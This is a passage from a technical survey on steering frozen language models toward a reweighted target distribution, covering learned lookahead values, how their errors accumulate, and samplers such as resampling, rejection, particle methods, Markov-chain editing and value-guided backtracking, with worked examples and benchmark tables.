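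Real grammars have far more branches, and convergence can be slow. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples per problem from Mistral-7B and measured how far the samples' average probability was from its value under the target. Over 15 string-manipulation problems, the total squared error was 2.26 with masking and 1.24 with ASAp. Over 15 problems with binary numbers, it was 1.85 with masking and 0.80 with ASAp. On some problems, ASAp had barely improved after all 2,000 samples.

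Better agreement with the target did not reliably produce more correct programs. On one problem, ASAp produced a correct program 1,588 times and masking 12 times, while on another, ASAp did so 69 times and masking 363 times. The two methods solved nearly the same set of problems. Sampling from the target preserves the base model's relative probabilities among valid programs, so it helps only if the base model assigns higher probability to the correct ones.

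### Learning the lookahead value

ASAp can correct an opening's value only after sampling that opening, so it cannot improve the first response to a new prompt. A trained network can estimate values for partial texts that were absent from its training data.

The simplest case is a property that a finished text either has or lacks. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) train a classifier to predict from a partial text whether the finished text will have the property. Each opening of a training text is a separate example with the finished text's label. The best possible prediction for an opening is the share of texts with that opening that have the property. If the base model wrote the training texts, this share is the lookahead value. Multiplying each candidate token's base probability by its lookahead value and rescaling gives the exact rule, which Yang and Klein derive from Bayes' rule.

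Suppose the property is that the response ends in B. In the two-token example, a perfect classifier would output 0.1 after an opening A and 0.5 after an opening B. The steered probability of opening with A is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.25), or 0.167, which matches the earlier result for banning responses that end in A.

In Yang and Klein's hardest test, the model was given the first line of each of the 154 couplets that end Shakespeare's sonnets and had to write the second. The new line had to have ten syllables in iambic metre, rhyme with the first and end a sentence. They trained three small classifiers, one for each requirement, on ten million texts from GPT-2 Medium, the frozen base model. The steered model met all the requirements 44 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for a fine-tuned version of GPT-2 and zero for GPT-2 alone. Its lines were less fluent, as perplexity under another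 model rose from 44 to 71. In one couplet, the steered model had written seven syllables and could have added its rhyme, "clear", immediately. It wrote "pretty" first, which made "clear" the tenth syllable.

To save computation, Yang and Klein scored only the 200 most probable tokens at each step and gave the rest a probability of zero. Because of this truncation and the classifiers' errors, their method cannot guarantee that the text has the desired property, whereas masking can.

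Most energies do not come from a yes-or-no property. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, train a network to predict the average reward of the responses that the base model would write from a partial response. They do this in two ways:

- The base model finishes many responses, and the network learns to predict the final reward from every opening. Minimising the squared error makes the best prediction equal to the average reward.
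- The network learns to match its own predictions one token later, averaged with the base model's probabilities, and uses the actual reward only at the end of the response. The training texts can then come from any source, but the program needs the base model's next-token probabilities.

During generation, the program multiplies the predicted average reward for each possible next token by a strength setting, takes the exponential, and multiplies the token's base probability by the result. The exact rule uses the average of the exponential instead of the exponential of the average. In the running example, the reward is the negative energy, which averages −2.07 after A and −1.15 after B. The exponentials of these averages are 0.126 and 0.316, so the method opens with A 28.5 per cent of the time, compared with the target of 25.7 per cent and 50 per cent under local reweighting.

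The gap grows when rewards vary widely. Suppose two openings are equally likely. After the first, one response in a hundred earns a reward of 10 and the rest earn 0. After the second, every response earns 0.2. The average rewards are 0.1 and 0.2, so the method makes the second opening slightly more likely. The average weights are about 221 and 1.22, so the target makes the first opening 181 times as likely as the second. Mudgal and colleagues prove that their rule is optimal for an objective that weighs expected reward against KL divergence one token at a time. They describe this objective as more restrictive and do not claim to sample from the whole-response target.

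A developer can get the exact lookahead value by regressing on the weights instead of the rewards. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) note in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that this converges to the true value with enough data and a network that can represent it. But the learned values, like estimates of Z, will be too low if the training samples miss rare responses with very large weights.

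### Combining values and changing their strength

The average of a product of weights generally differs from the product of their averages. Yang and Klein multiplied the outputs of their three classifiers, which is correct only if metre, rhyme and sentence endings are independent of each other given the text so far.

Suppose a developer applies the running example's penalty twice, so that responses ending in A have a weight of 0.01. The exact lookahead values are then 0.109 after A and 0.505 after B, so A should come first 18 per cent of the time. Squaring the old lookahead values instead gives 0.036 and 0.303, so A comes first only 11 per cent of the time.

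Applying a penalty twice has the same effect as halving β, so a developer cannot change β after training just by scaling the logarithm of a learned lookahead value. Yang and Klein note that this scaling is easy but departs from Bayes' rule, and they do not use it.

Lookahead values also depend on the base model. If the base model in the example wrote A after A half the time instead of nine times in ten, the value after A would be 0.55 instead of 0.19 with the same energy. Mudgal and colleagues nevertheless report that a network trained with one base model improved another without retraining. This is plausible when the two models would continue a text in similar ways, but even a network that predicted the first model's values perfectly would not steer the second exactly.

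### Reward models that score each token

An autoregressive reward model is a second language model trained so that the sum of its next-token log-probabilities serves as the reward for a response. *GenARM* (2024) introduced this design for steering frozen models. According to *PARM* (2025), training uses pairs of responses from the base model, with the better one labeled. During generation, the program multiplies the base model's probability for each token by the reward model's probability raised to the power 1/β, then rescales the results to sum to 1. One pass through the reward model scores the whole vocabulary. *UniARM* (2026) describes extensions that combine several such rewards according to a user's stated preferences.

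A reward model of this kind accounts for later tokens, but not for how likely the base model is to write them. Suppose training fits the rewards in the running example perfectly, with β equal to 1. The reward model's probabilities for whole responses must then be proportional to the weights, 0.1, 1, 0.1 and 1, so it opens with A or B equally often and then writes B ten times as often as A. Multiplying by the base probabilities leaves the probability of opening with A at 0.5, and 28 per cent of responses end in A, the same as with local reweighting.

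If a reward model gave A a probability of 0.257 as the first token and kept the same second-token probabilities, the product would match the target. But its total reward for BA would be 1.06 higher than for AA, although the two have the same energy. Training on preference data that shows no difference between AA and BA would remove this gap.

### Scoring partial text with a model trained on complete text

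Some methods apply an ordinary reward model to partial responses instead of training a special network. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, object that the reward model's training does not determine these scores. Bradley–Terry training compares only complete responses, so two reward models can give the same scores to every complete response and entirely different scores to partial ones. Their Theorem 1 states that a partial response can receive any score.

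They give the example of a reward that is zero until the last token and takes its proper value only there. This reward fits the preference data perfectly, yet sampling with it follows the base model at every step except the last. The theorem shows that training permits such a reward, but it doesn't predict whether a network will learn one. A real reward model may score partial responses sensibly because they resemble complete ones.

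Rashid and colleagues therefore train the reward model on partial responses as well. If people preferred one response to another, the first i tokens of the preferred response count as better than the first i tokens of the other. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the difference between the scores of two partial responses gives the probability that a response beginning with the first will be preferred to a response beginning with the second in the preference data.

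This gives every partial score a definite meaning, but the score still differs from the lookahead value because it reflects continuations in the preference data rather than the base model's, and measures a probability of winning rather than an average weight. Rashid and colleagues prove that each next-token distribution is proportional to a ratio of two reweighted models, one for texts of i tokens and one for texts of i − 1. These models generally do not come from a single target distribution over whole responses. Rashid and colleagues accept this in exchange for a method whose computation grows only linearly with the length of the text.

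One test compared this training with a complete-text reward model on summaries of Reddit posts, using a frozen GPT-2 Large and always choosing the highest-scoring token. The average reward, as scored by a separate model, was 2.06 with the new training and 1.57 without it. Sampling tokens instead raised the new training's average to 2.36. On a dialogue task, the best version of the new training was ahead by only 0.09, less than the standard error. The reward model had to be run separately on each of the ten most probable tokens at every step. This added 4.3 times the base model's computation for GPT-2 Large but only 0.47 times for the larger Llama-2-7B.

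*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) instead scores a partial response by its best possible completion. This works for finding the single highest-scoring response, but not for sampling from the target distribution. In the running example, the best completion after either opening ends in B and has no penalty, so both openings get the same score and A again comes first half the time.

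### How small errors accumulate

A learned lookahead value always has some error. Rohatgi and colleagues show that even a small error can ruin a long response when a program applies the exact next-token rule to the learned values.

In their Example 3.1, the base model chooses among three tokens, a, b and c, with equal probability. The rule forbids c, so under the target, a and b are equally likely at every position. The learned values are too high by a fraction ε when the latest token is a, and exact otherwise. If ε is 10 per cent, the program chooses a with probability 1.1/2.1, or about 0.524, instead of 0.5.

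| Length in tokens | Expected number of a's under the target | Expected number with the learned values | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 0.48 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 4.8 |

The shift in the count grows in proportion to the length, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the length. The two distributions overlap heavily at 100 tokens but barely at 10,000, where a reader could nearly always tell from the count which one produced a text. To keep the distributions close, ε has to shrink at least as fast as one over the square root of the length.

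In Example 3.2, the learned value of a partial response is the true value of the same response without its latest token. The base model writes 0s and 1s with equal probability, and each 1 lowers the energy by 1, so the target makes each token a 1 with probability e/(1 + e), or 0.73. The learned value is always within a factor of two of the correct value, but it is the same for both candidate tokens, so it cancels when the program rescales the probabilities. Steering therefore has no effect, and the output averages 50 ones in 100 tokens, where the target averages 73. The distance from the target is 0.12 nats per token, or 12 nats over 100 tokens.

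The late value is still useful because it shows whether the previous token was a good choice. A sampler that can delete tokens can use it, and Rohatgi and colleagues build such a sampler.

These failures do not occur if the learned values, like true lookahead values, satisfy the recursion given earlier, in which the value before a token equals the average of the values after it. The learned values are then the exact values for some other set of weights. The intermediate values cancel along the response, and the program samples exactly from the target that those other weights define. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that in this case the error does not grow with length. If every learned weight is within 10 per cent of the true one, Z is also within 10 per cent, and no response's probability is off by more than a factor of 1.21, whatever its length.

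In Example 3.1 the recursion fails at every step. After an a, the learned value is 10 per cent too high, but the average of the values one token later is only 5 per cent too high. After a b, the learned value is correct, but the average is again 5 per cent too high. These mismatches do not cancel, so each token adds an error. Ordinary regression on finished responses does not force a network to satisfy the recursion, so long outputs may not follow the target even when the average error on partial responses is low.

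## Drawing samples from the reweighted model

Errors in learned lookahead values can add up over a long response. But a program can compute the energy of a finished response exactly, and most samplers use that energy to correct earlier mistakes. The samplers differ in how much text the base model has to write and in whether their failures are easy to notice.

### Resampling and best-of-N

Deng and colleagues generate text by resampling, which needs no lookahead values. The program draws n complete responses from the base model and picks one with probability proportional to its weight.

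As the number of drafts n grows, the distribution of the picked response approaches the target. When n is small, it stays closer to the base model's distribution, because the program can pick only from the drafts it drew. For example, if every draft ends in A, the output also ends in A.

Best-of-N draws the same kind of batch but returns the response with the highest score, meaning the lowest energy. The table shows how often each method returns a response ending in A in the two-token example, assuming best-of-N breaks ties at random.

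| Responses drawn | Resampling | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 53% | 49% |
| 10 | 24% | 2.8% |
| 100 | 19.3% | practically 0% |
| Target | 18.9% | 18.9% |

As the number of drafts grows, resampling converges to the target. Best-of-N is short of the target with four drafts, past it with five, and moves further away as N increases. Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the drafts, so it has no β to set, and N determines how strongly the score affects the choice. A larger N also favours responses whose scores are too high by mistake.

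Deng and colleagues drew 10,000 continuations for each one they used in their human evaluation. For a 40-token text, that means generating 400,000 tokens, though a computer can generate the continuations in parallel. They also restricted the base model to its ten most probable tokens at each step to improve the quality of the batch. Because of this restriction, increasing the batch size would make the samples converge to a reweighted version of the restricted model, not the full one.

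One check compared the average log-probability a model assigned to its own samples with the average it assigned to real text. The gap was 21.64 for the base model and 6.20 for the reweighted model, so resampling produced text statistically closer to real writing. A small gap is necessary but not sufficient for a good match.

### Effective sample size

A batch is of little use for resampling if one response has nearly all the weight. The effective sample size measures this:

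effective sample size = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²)

The effective sample size is roughly the number of exact samples from the target that would estimate an average as accurately as the weighted responses do. It equals n, the number of responses drawn, when all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 when one weight is much larger than the rest combined.

If seven of ten drafts in the two-token example end in A, the weights add up to 3.7 and their squares to 3.07, so the effective sample size is 13.69/3.07, or about 4.5. In large batches of n drafts, it approaches n/(1 + V), where V is the variance of the weights divided by Z². Here V is 1.24, so the effective sample size is about 45 per cent of the draws. For a hard rule, it is the number of permitted drafts. GPT-2 used the word "amazing" in 4,600 of a million texts, so if a rule required that word, 10,000 drafts would give an effective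 sample size of about 46.

A low effective sample size indicates that resampling has failed, but a high one does not prove that it worked. In the earlier example, one text in a million has a weight of ten million. A batch of 1,000 almost always misses that text, so its measured effective sample size is 1,000, while n/(1 + V) with the true V is about 0.001.

### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling produces exact samples from the target distribution using a finite number of drafts. The program draws a response x from the base model, keeps it with probability exp(−E(x))/M, and otherwise starts again. The number M must be at least as large as every weight exp(−E(x)). Sandbank's keep-or-discard procedure is the simplest case, in which no weight exceeds 1, so M can be 1.

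The average number of drafts per accepted response is M/Z. In the two-token example, M is 1 and Z is 0.37, so the average is 2.7. If M is the largest weight that occurs, M/Z is also the largest ratio of a response's target probability to its base probability. Rohatgi and colleagues call this maximum the sequence-level coverage coefficient.

If the energy function's output never falls below −m, setting M to exp(m) is safe, but this may be far above any weight that occurs, in which case the program will discard nearly every draft. If M is too small, responses with weights above M appear too rarely in the output. The program can detect this error whenever it draws such a response. The most common sign of a problem is a long run of discarded drafts.

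Rejection sampling has no error but takes an unpredictable amount of computation. Resampling takes a fixed amount, so a program with a deadline may have to use it even when M is known, although the size of resampling's error is unknown.

### Rejecting whole responses or single tokens

A program with lookahead values can use rejection sampling one token at a time. It draws a candidate token v from the base model and keeps it with a probability proportional to L(sv), the lookahead value of the text s followed by v. If the lookahead values are exact, the samples follow the target distribution exactly.

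In the two-token example, the lookahead values are 0.19 after an opening A and 0.55 after an opening B. The program always keeps B and keeps A with probability 0.19/0.55, or 0.35. It then keeps or rejects the second token in the same way, using the final weights. The program generates 4.2 tokens on average for each finished response, compared with 5.4 when it rejects whole responses.

The gap between whole-response and per-token rejection is small for two tokens but grows exponentially with length. Suppose the target doubles the probability of each token in a response of H tokens. The response is then 2^H times as probable under the target as under the base model, so whole-response rejection needs at least 2^H drafts on average. If no token's probability more than doubles, per-token rejection needs about two candidates for each token, or 2H in total.

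In the all-zeros coin-toss task of Botta and colleagues, each added token doubles the expected number of attempts under whole-response rejection. Generating 20 tokens therefore takes about 21 million model calls on average, compared with 40 under per-token rejection. The second figure assumes a perfect prefix checker, which always correctly determines whether a partial text can still become valid. A learned checker makes mistakes, and computing a perfect one can be as hard as solving the original problem.

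Botta and colleagues also test a version that backtracks. When the checker rejects the text, the program erases the last few tokens and replaces them with the base model's most probable choices, up to a set number of times. They do this because they found that unusual openings cause the generator to make mistakes. In writing test cases for Python functions, backtracking improved accuracy, diversity and efficiency over ordinary rejection methods. But it is not designed to sample from the target distribution, and always choosing the most probable token changes the proportions among valid outputs.

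### Particle methods

Particle methods, also known as sequential Monte Carlo, apply resampling during generation instead of only at the end. The program keeps K partial responses, called particles, and a guide ψ, which is an estimate of the lookahead value. At each step, it

1. adds one token to every particle, drawn from a next-token distribution q,
2. gives each particle the weight (P(v | s) / q(v | s)) · (ψ(sv) / ψ(s)), where v is the new token, and
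3. draws K particles from the current set, with replacement, in proportion to these weights.

Step 3 may copy promising particles several times and tends to drop poor ones. At the last token, the program uses the true weight exp(−E(x)) instead of ψ(sv). It then picks one finished response with probability proportional to its final weight.

Suppose K is 100 in the two-token example, the base model chooses the tokens, and the guide is exact. About 50 particles start with A and 50 with B. Their weights are in the ratio 0.19 to 0.55, so copying leaves about 26 A's and 74 B's, close to the target proportions. The base model then adds the second token. The final weights are 0.1/0.19, or 0.53, for AA and 1/0.19, or 5.3, for AB. These weights bring the finished responses to their target proportions.

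The guide's errors cancel in the same way. Step 2 multiplies by ψ(sv), and the next step divides by it, so only the energy of the finished response remains. The output therefore approaches the target as K grows, even if the guide is poor. If the guide gives every partial response the same value and the base model chooses the tokens, the method is the same as plain resampling.

With a limited K, a poor guide can eliminate openings that would have led to good responses, and no later step can bring them back. The visible sign is that most of the final particles share the same opening because they descend from one or two early ones. The program can copy particles less often by waiting until the effective sample size of the weights falls below a threshold. In the story-writing test by Zhao and colleagues, this gave similar results to copying at every step.

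The particles can also show how accurate the sampler is. Zhao and colleagues prove that the gap between their lower and upper bounds on log Z limits how far the distribution of a returned response can be from the target.

### Training the guide

The distribution q can be the base model or the base model adjusted by the guide. Zhao and colleagues prove that the guide-adjusted version, with probabilities proportional to P(v | s)ψ(sv), minimizes the variance of the weights at a single step. With a good guide, most of the steering comes from sampling from this version, which is why copying particles made no difference in their story-writing test.

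Zhao and colleagues train the guide contrastively, raising ψ on partial responses taken from target samples and lowering it on those that are likely under the current guide. This minimises the KL divergence from the target's distribution over partial responses to the guide's, separately at each length. They hope that this direction of the divergence keeps the program from discarding too many partial responses early. If exact target samples are not available, the program uses weighted samples from its own particles.

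The table shows the divergence from the target to the guided model, in nats, for several training methods. Each guided model generated single responses without copying particles. For comparison, the last row shows a model that Zhao and colleagues retrained to match the target.

| Training method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 1.07 | 0.47 | 8.87 |
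| Matching the guide's own value one token later | 1.42 | 0.81 | 14.96 |
| Telling target openings from base-model openings | 1.98 | 0.59 | 7.43 |
| Predicting the final property, as in FUDGE | 2.00 | 0.77 | 19.85 |
| Retrained model | 1.12 | 0.57 | 4.90 |

The contrastive guide did best on the first two tasks, where it matched or beat retraining. Retraining was clearly better at infilling, where exact target samples were available for training. The infilling divergences are large for every method, so a program would still need particles to get close to that target. All these tests used small models.

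Some particle methods don't use a trained guide. According to Zhao and colleagues, Lew and others (2023) score partial responses using information from the current token or a few tokens ahead. Rohatgi and colleagues list work by Loula and others (2025) among methods that use a heuristic measure of progress. Such scores are most useful when violations show up early, as grammar errors often do, and less useful when the energy depends on how the response ends.

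### Markov-chain editing

A Markov-chain sampler starts with a complete response and changes it repeatedly. The standard version is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. From the current response x, the program proposes a new response x′ with probability q(x′ | x) and accepts it with probability

min( 1, P(x′) exp(−E(x′)) q(x | x′) / ( P(x) exp(−E(x)) q(x′ | x) ) )

If the sampler rejects the proposed response x′, it keeps the current response x. The normalizing constant Z cancels from the acceptance ratio. When responses are in their target proportions, the acceptance rule makes moves from x to x′ as frequent as moves from x′ to x, so further steps preserve those proportions.

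If the base model proposes an entirely new response each time, the base probabilities cancel as well, and only the ratio of the weights remains. In the two-token example, the program always accepts a move from AA to BB and accepts the reverse move 10 per cent of the time.

Smaller edits are more likely to be accepted, but they make the sampler explore more slowly. In Mix and Match, Mireshghallah and colleagues hide one token of the current text, use BERT to propose a replacement, and use the total energy to decide whether to accept it. This suits revision tasks such as reversing the sentiment of a review, because each edit leaves the other words in place.

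The chain converges to the target only if its edits can eventually lead from any permitted response to any other. Suppose a response has two tokens, each A or B, and a hard rule requires them to match, so only AA and BB are permitted. A chain that changes one token at a time can never get from AA to BB, because it would have to pass through AB or BA. If the rule were a large finite penalty instead of a ban, the chain could get there but might take a very long time.

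No general formula gives the number of steps a text sampler needs. Two warning signs are a very low acceptance rate and separate runs whose results depend on their starting text. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence of success if they all started from similar text.

### Sampling from powers of the base model

Karan and Du, in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), apply Markov-chain editing to a target that needs no reward or training. They raise the base probability of each response to a power α and rescale:

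P*(x) = P(x)^α / Z

Reweighting the base model with the energy −(α − 1) log P(x), where α > 1, shifts probability toward responses that are already likely under the base model.

Sampling at a lower temperature raises each next-token probability to the same power and normalises each step separately, which gives a different distribution from the whole-response target. With α = 4 in the two-token example, the target gives AA a probability of 84 per cent, but low-temperature sampling gives it only 50 per cent. The first token is still an even choice at the lower temperature, although the base model is much more certain of what follows A than of what follows B. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) describes a result by Ji and others that the exact next-token distribution is the low-temperature one multiplied by a factor for future quality. That factor has the same role as the lookahead value.

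The sampler builds the response in blocks. After the base model adds a block, the sampler picks a random position in the response so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and accepts or rejects the rewrite. It repeats this several times before moving to the next block. With 16 blocks and ten rewrites per block, the model writes about 43 times as many tokens as it would for a single response.

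Karan and Du report that the sampler matches, and sometimes exceeds, the accuracy of a leading reinforcement learning method on reasoning tasks. The gain does not appear for every model and task. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested the sampler with α = 4 on Qwen3-4B-Base, using problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

| Problems | Most probable token each time | Ordinary sampling | Markov chain |
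|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 13.33% | 9.58% | 13.75% |
| AIME 2022–2024 (90 problems) | 11.11% | 10.00% | 10.00% |

On the 2025 problems, the chain did better than ordinary sampling but only about as well as always choosing the most probable token, which needs only one response. On the larger set of older problems, it gave no improvement.

The share of responses without a final answer also rose from 12.2 to 22.4 per cent, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7 to 13.1 per cent. Repetitive text can have a high probability under a language model, so part of the problem may come from the target distribution rather than the sampler. A variant that edited only at positions chosen by a classifier solved 24.17 per cent of problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 30.00 per cent for ordinary sampling.

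Several later methods make sampling more efficient. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) restarts the text where the model is uncertain about the next token, instead of at random positions. *Sample Where You Struggle* also concentrates its edits on uncertain positions and skips blocks that have none. *Power-SMC* (2026) replaces the chain with a particle method, which can extend many responses in parallel. It was 7 to 40 times faster than the chain and at least as accurate in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

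### A random walk that can erase tokens

Rohatgi and colleagues built a sampler called VGB, for value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking. It moves among partial responses, using a learned estimate V(s) of the lookahead value. At each step, the program does nothing with probability 1/2. Otherwise it chooses among these moves in proportion to their scores:

- adding a token v, with score P(v | s)V(sv)
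- erasing the last token, with score V(s)

The sampler can only add to an empty response and only erase from a finished one. For a finished response x, V is the exact weight exp(−E(x)).

Multiplying every score at s by P(s) shows why this works. The score for adding v becomes P(sv)V(sv), and so does the score for erasing v from sv. Each link between a text and its one-token extension therefore has the same score in both directions. Over a long run, such a walk visits each text in proportion to the total score of its links. A finished response x has only one link, with score P(x)exp(−E(x)), so finished responses appear in their target proportions even if the values of partial responses are wrong.

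Errors in the values slow the walk. Under Theorem 4.1, if every value is within a constant factor of the true one, a walk of about H² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, gets as close to the target as desired for a response of H tokens. Closeness is measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outputs.

The walk may stop at an unfinished response, so the program has to repeat it about H times, for H³ steps in total. Rohatgi and colleagues say that making the walk stay longer at finished responses would reduce the total to about H². For a 1,000-token response, that is still about a million steps, ignoring constant factors, compared with 1,000 for ordinary generation. A program can shorten the walk by adding and erasing chunks of text instead of single tokens.

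Erasing tokens solves the problem of values that arrive one token late. In the earlier example, where the target favours 1s over 0s, the value does not help in choosing a token, but it affects whether the walk keeps that token. When the program moves, it erases a 0 about 65 per cent of the time and a 1 about 41 per cent, so it tends to remove bad choices after making them.

A second theorem does not require the exact energy and covers values that are accurate only on average over the target's responses. Its guarantee is weaker, since for most responses the target would produce, the sampler's probability may be lower than the target's by up to a factor proportional to H. The proven bound on the number of steps grows as H⁵.

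### Tests of the random walk

To save time, the tested program stops as soon as it reaches a finished response. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that this can bias the output. If the estimate in the two-token example gives both openings a value of 1, the full walk still produces the target, in which 25.7 per cent of responses open with A. Stopping at the first finished response raises this to 31 per cent, still much closer to the target than the 50 per cent under local reweighting.

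The tests used small models and tasks:

- On the three-token task where small errors accumulate, VGB stayed closer to the target than per-token rejection did, and its advantage grew with length.
- On a bracket-matching task, no setting of blockwise best-of-N or blockwise rejection beat it on both accuracy and diversity. The comparison allowed the other methods about as many model queries.
- On Python test cases written by Qwen-2.5-0.5B, its error in the distribution of lengths was 69.8, compared with 92.2 for per-token rejection. The two methods were similar in the types of objects tested and the number of distinct cases.
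- On 32-token sentences without the letter "e", GPT-4o-mini judged its text more coherent than text from masking. This test used no trained value, only a fixed discount for each token still to be written.

Rohatgi and colleagues say these gains mostly required extra computation. If a walk keeps adding and erasing the same few tokens, or seldom reaches a finished response, that is a sign that the values are steering it in the wrong direction.

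### Estimating lookahead values during generation

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ETS*, estimate lookahead values by letting the model finish the response, so they need no trained guide. Their program divides generation into I stages. In each stage, it

1. draws M candidate continuations from the base model,
2. completes each candidate K times and averages the weights of the finished responses, and
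3. picks one candidate in proportion to its average.

With one stage and a β close to 0, this becomes best-of-N. The total variation distance from the target shrinks as M and K grow, but the proven bound on this distance increases with the number of stages because the program never revisits a choice. Li and colleagues still found that more stages improved accuracy in practice, and they recommend four or eight stages with K = 3.

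A faster version, ETS-IS, uses a smaller model to generate the completions. It multiplies each completion's weight by its probability under the large model divided by its probability under the small one, which corrects, on average, for using the smaller model. If the two models differ greatly, a few completions dominate the average and the estimate becomes unreliable.

The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, an ordinary next-token model, averaged over four benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding.

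| Method | Average accuracy | Time relative to one response |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60.6% | 1 |
| Best-of-N | 66.3% | 5.16 |
| ETS-IS | 66.5% | 5.26 |
| ETS | 69.3% | 7.35 |

Karan and Du's sampler took 41.8 times as long as the base model and nearly six times as long as ETS. Li and colleagues ran both samplers on three benchmarks, where ETS scored higher on MATH500 and GPQA and slightly lower on HumanEval. The faster version had no real advantage over best-of-N on this model.

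In these tests, the reward was 1 if a completion's answer matched the majority of the model's own answers and 0 otherwise. This requires no outside judge, but it also rewards mistakes that the model makes consistently.

### Learned acceptance thresholds

Per-token rejection needs an upper limit on the value of the next candidate. In the two-token example, that limit is 0.55 for the first token, but a program usually cannot check every candidate to find it. The largest weight, 1, is a safe limit for all positions, but using it raises the average number of draws for the first token from 1.5 to 2.7.

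In *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026) train a limit that depends on the text so far, set so that candidates exceed it at most a chosen share δ of the time. The program accepts every candidate above the limit, so the best candidates appear less often than they should. A smaller δ reduces this error but requires more draws. Madhow and colleagues bound the distance between the resulting distribution and the one that exact rejection would give with the same learned values. Errors in those values are a further source of error.

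The trained limits reduced model queries the most on a non-language task, generating points from a two-dimensional distribution. They used 12.5 times fewer queries there than rejection sampling and 7 times fewer than best-of-N.

The language-model tests used LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model. One prompt asked for a three-sentence story whose sentences began with A, B and C, and each correct letter earned a third of the reward. On this prompt, the method used 20 to 40 per cent fewer queries than best-of-N to reach a similar reward.

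| Method | Average reward | Queries relative to one response |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.766 | 1.00 |
| Best of two | 0.893 | 2.00 |
| Trained limits, β = 0.1 | 0.917 | 1.59 |
| Rejection sampling, β = 0.1 | 0.923 | 12.60 |

In these experiments, the method used about one-eighth as many queries as rejection sampling, with no clear loss of reward. The query counts exclude training the value estimate and the limits, which is worthwhile only if the developer generates many responses. The method also applies in principle to next-token models, but the experiments did not include one.

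### Choosing a sampler

The choice of sampling method depends mainly on whether the developer has a usable lookahead estimate and whether the outputs must follow the target distribution or only score well.

| Sampler | When it suits | Guarantee | Cost | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | One high-scoring answer is enough | None for the target's proportions | N drafts in parallel | Scores rise but the text gets no better |
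| Resampling | The base model often writes favoured responses | Approaches the target as n grows | n drafts in parallel | Low effective sample size |
| Whole-response rejection | Exact samples matter and M is known | Exact | M/Z drafts on average | Long runs of discarded drafts |
| Per-token rejection | Lookahead values are nearly exact | Exact only with exact values | A few candidates per token | Finished responses have unexpectedly high energies |
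| Particles | A rough guide exists and memory allows many responses | Approaches the target as K grows | K responses in parallel | Most particles share one opening |
| Markov chain | The task is to revise an existing text | Approaches the target if edits can reach every permitted text | Many edits in sequence | Few accepted edits, or runs that disagree |
| VGB | Values are within a constant factor and proportions matter | Close to the target after about H² steps per run | Many additions and erasures in sequence | The walk rarely finishes a response |
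| ETS | No trained guide exists but completions are cheap | Approaches the target as M and K grow | I × M × K completions | Repeated estimates for one candidate differ widely |

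## What the frozen probabilities make impossible or too costly

Every sampler described so far starts from text that the base model proposes. Even if the energy is exactly right and the sampler makes no errors, the base probabilities still determine which responses can appear, how much a given energy can change their probabilities, and how many drafts a program must generate to find them.

### Zero probability and low probability

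A residual energy function cannot introduce a response that the base model gives probability 0. The target distribution is P*(x) = P(x) exp(−E(x)) / Z, and if P(x) is zero, multiplying it by any finite weight still gives zero. The same is true of a class of responses with total probability 0, because its target probability is a sum of such products.

Neural language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero on their own. The softmax exponentiates the token scores and normalises them, so every token gets a positive probability. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) point out in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* that every text then has a positive probability too. Retraining does not create zeros either. In an example from *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024), a model fine-tuned on texts without the word "bad"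 can still write it.

Some sampling settings give tokens zero probability. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the two-token example, a top-p setting of 0.9 removes B after an opening A, because A alone already has probability 0.9. AB then cannot appear, although it should make up 13.5 per cent of the target.

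The effect of top-p sampling builds up over a long response. A setting of 0.95 removes at most 5 per cent of the probability at each step. If it removed the full 5 per cent every time, 87 per cent of the 40-token responses that the unrestricted model writes would become impossible. A length limit also gives probability 0 to every longer response.

A developer can remove these zeros by changing the settings, although the cut-offs also keep out poor text. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) turned off both cut-offs in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* to keep their target unaltered. The base model may also give a wanted response a positive but tiny probability, and no setting removes this obstacle.

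### The most that a bounded energy can do

Suppose that every energy lies between m and m + R, so that R is the energy's range. For any class C of responses, the largest possible weight inside C is exp(−m) and the smallest possible weight outside it is exp(−m − R). Therefore

Σ P(x) exp(−E(x)) over C ≤ P(C) · exp(−m)

Σ P(x) exp(−E(x)) outside C ≥ P(not C) · exp(−m − R)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels Z and m:

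P*(C) / P*(not C) ≤ exp(R) · P(C) / P(not C)

Swapping the roles of C and its complement shows that the odds of C cannot fall by more than a factor of exp(R) either. By the odds rule, a fixed penalty on the whole class reaches this limit exactly. So if the base model shows a behaviour with positive probability, a bounded penalty makes it rarer but never removes it.

The bound also limits how much an energy can raise a class's probability. If a developer restricts an energy network's output to values between −5 and 5, the range is 10 nats and the odds can rise at most 22,026-fold. That would raise a probability of one in a million to about 2.2 per cent.

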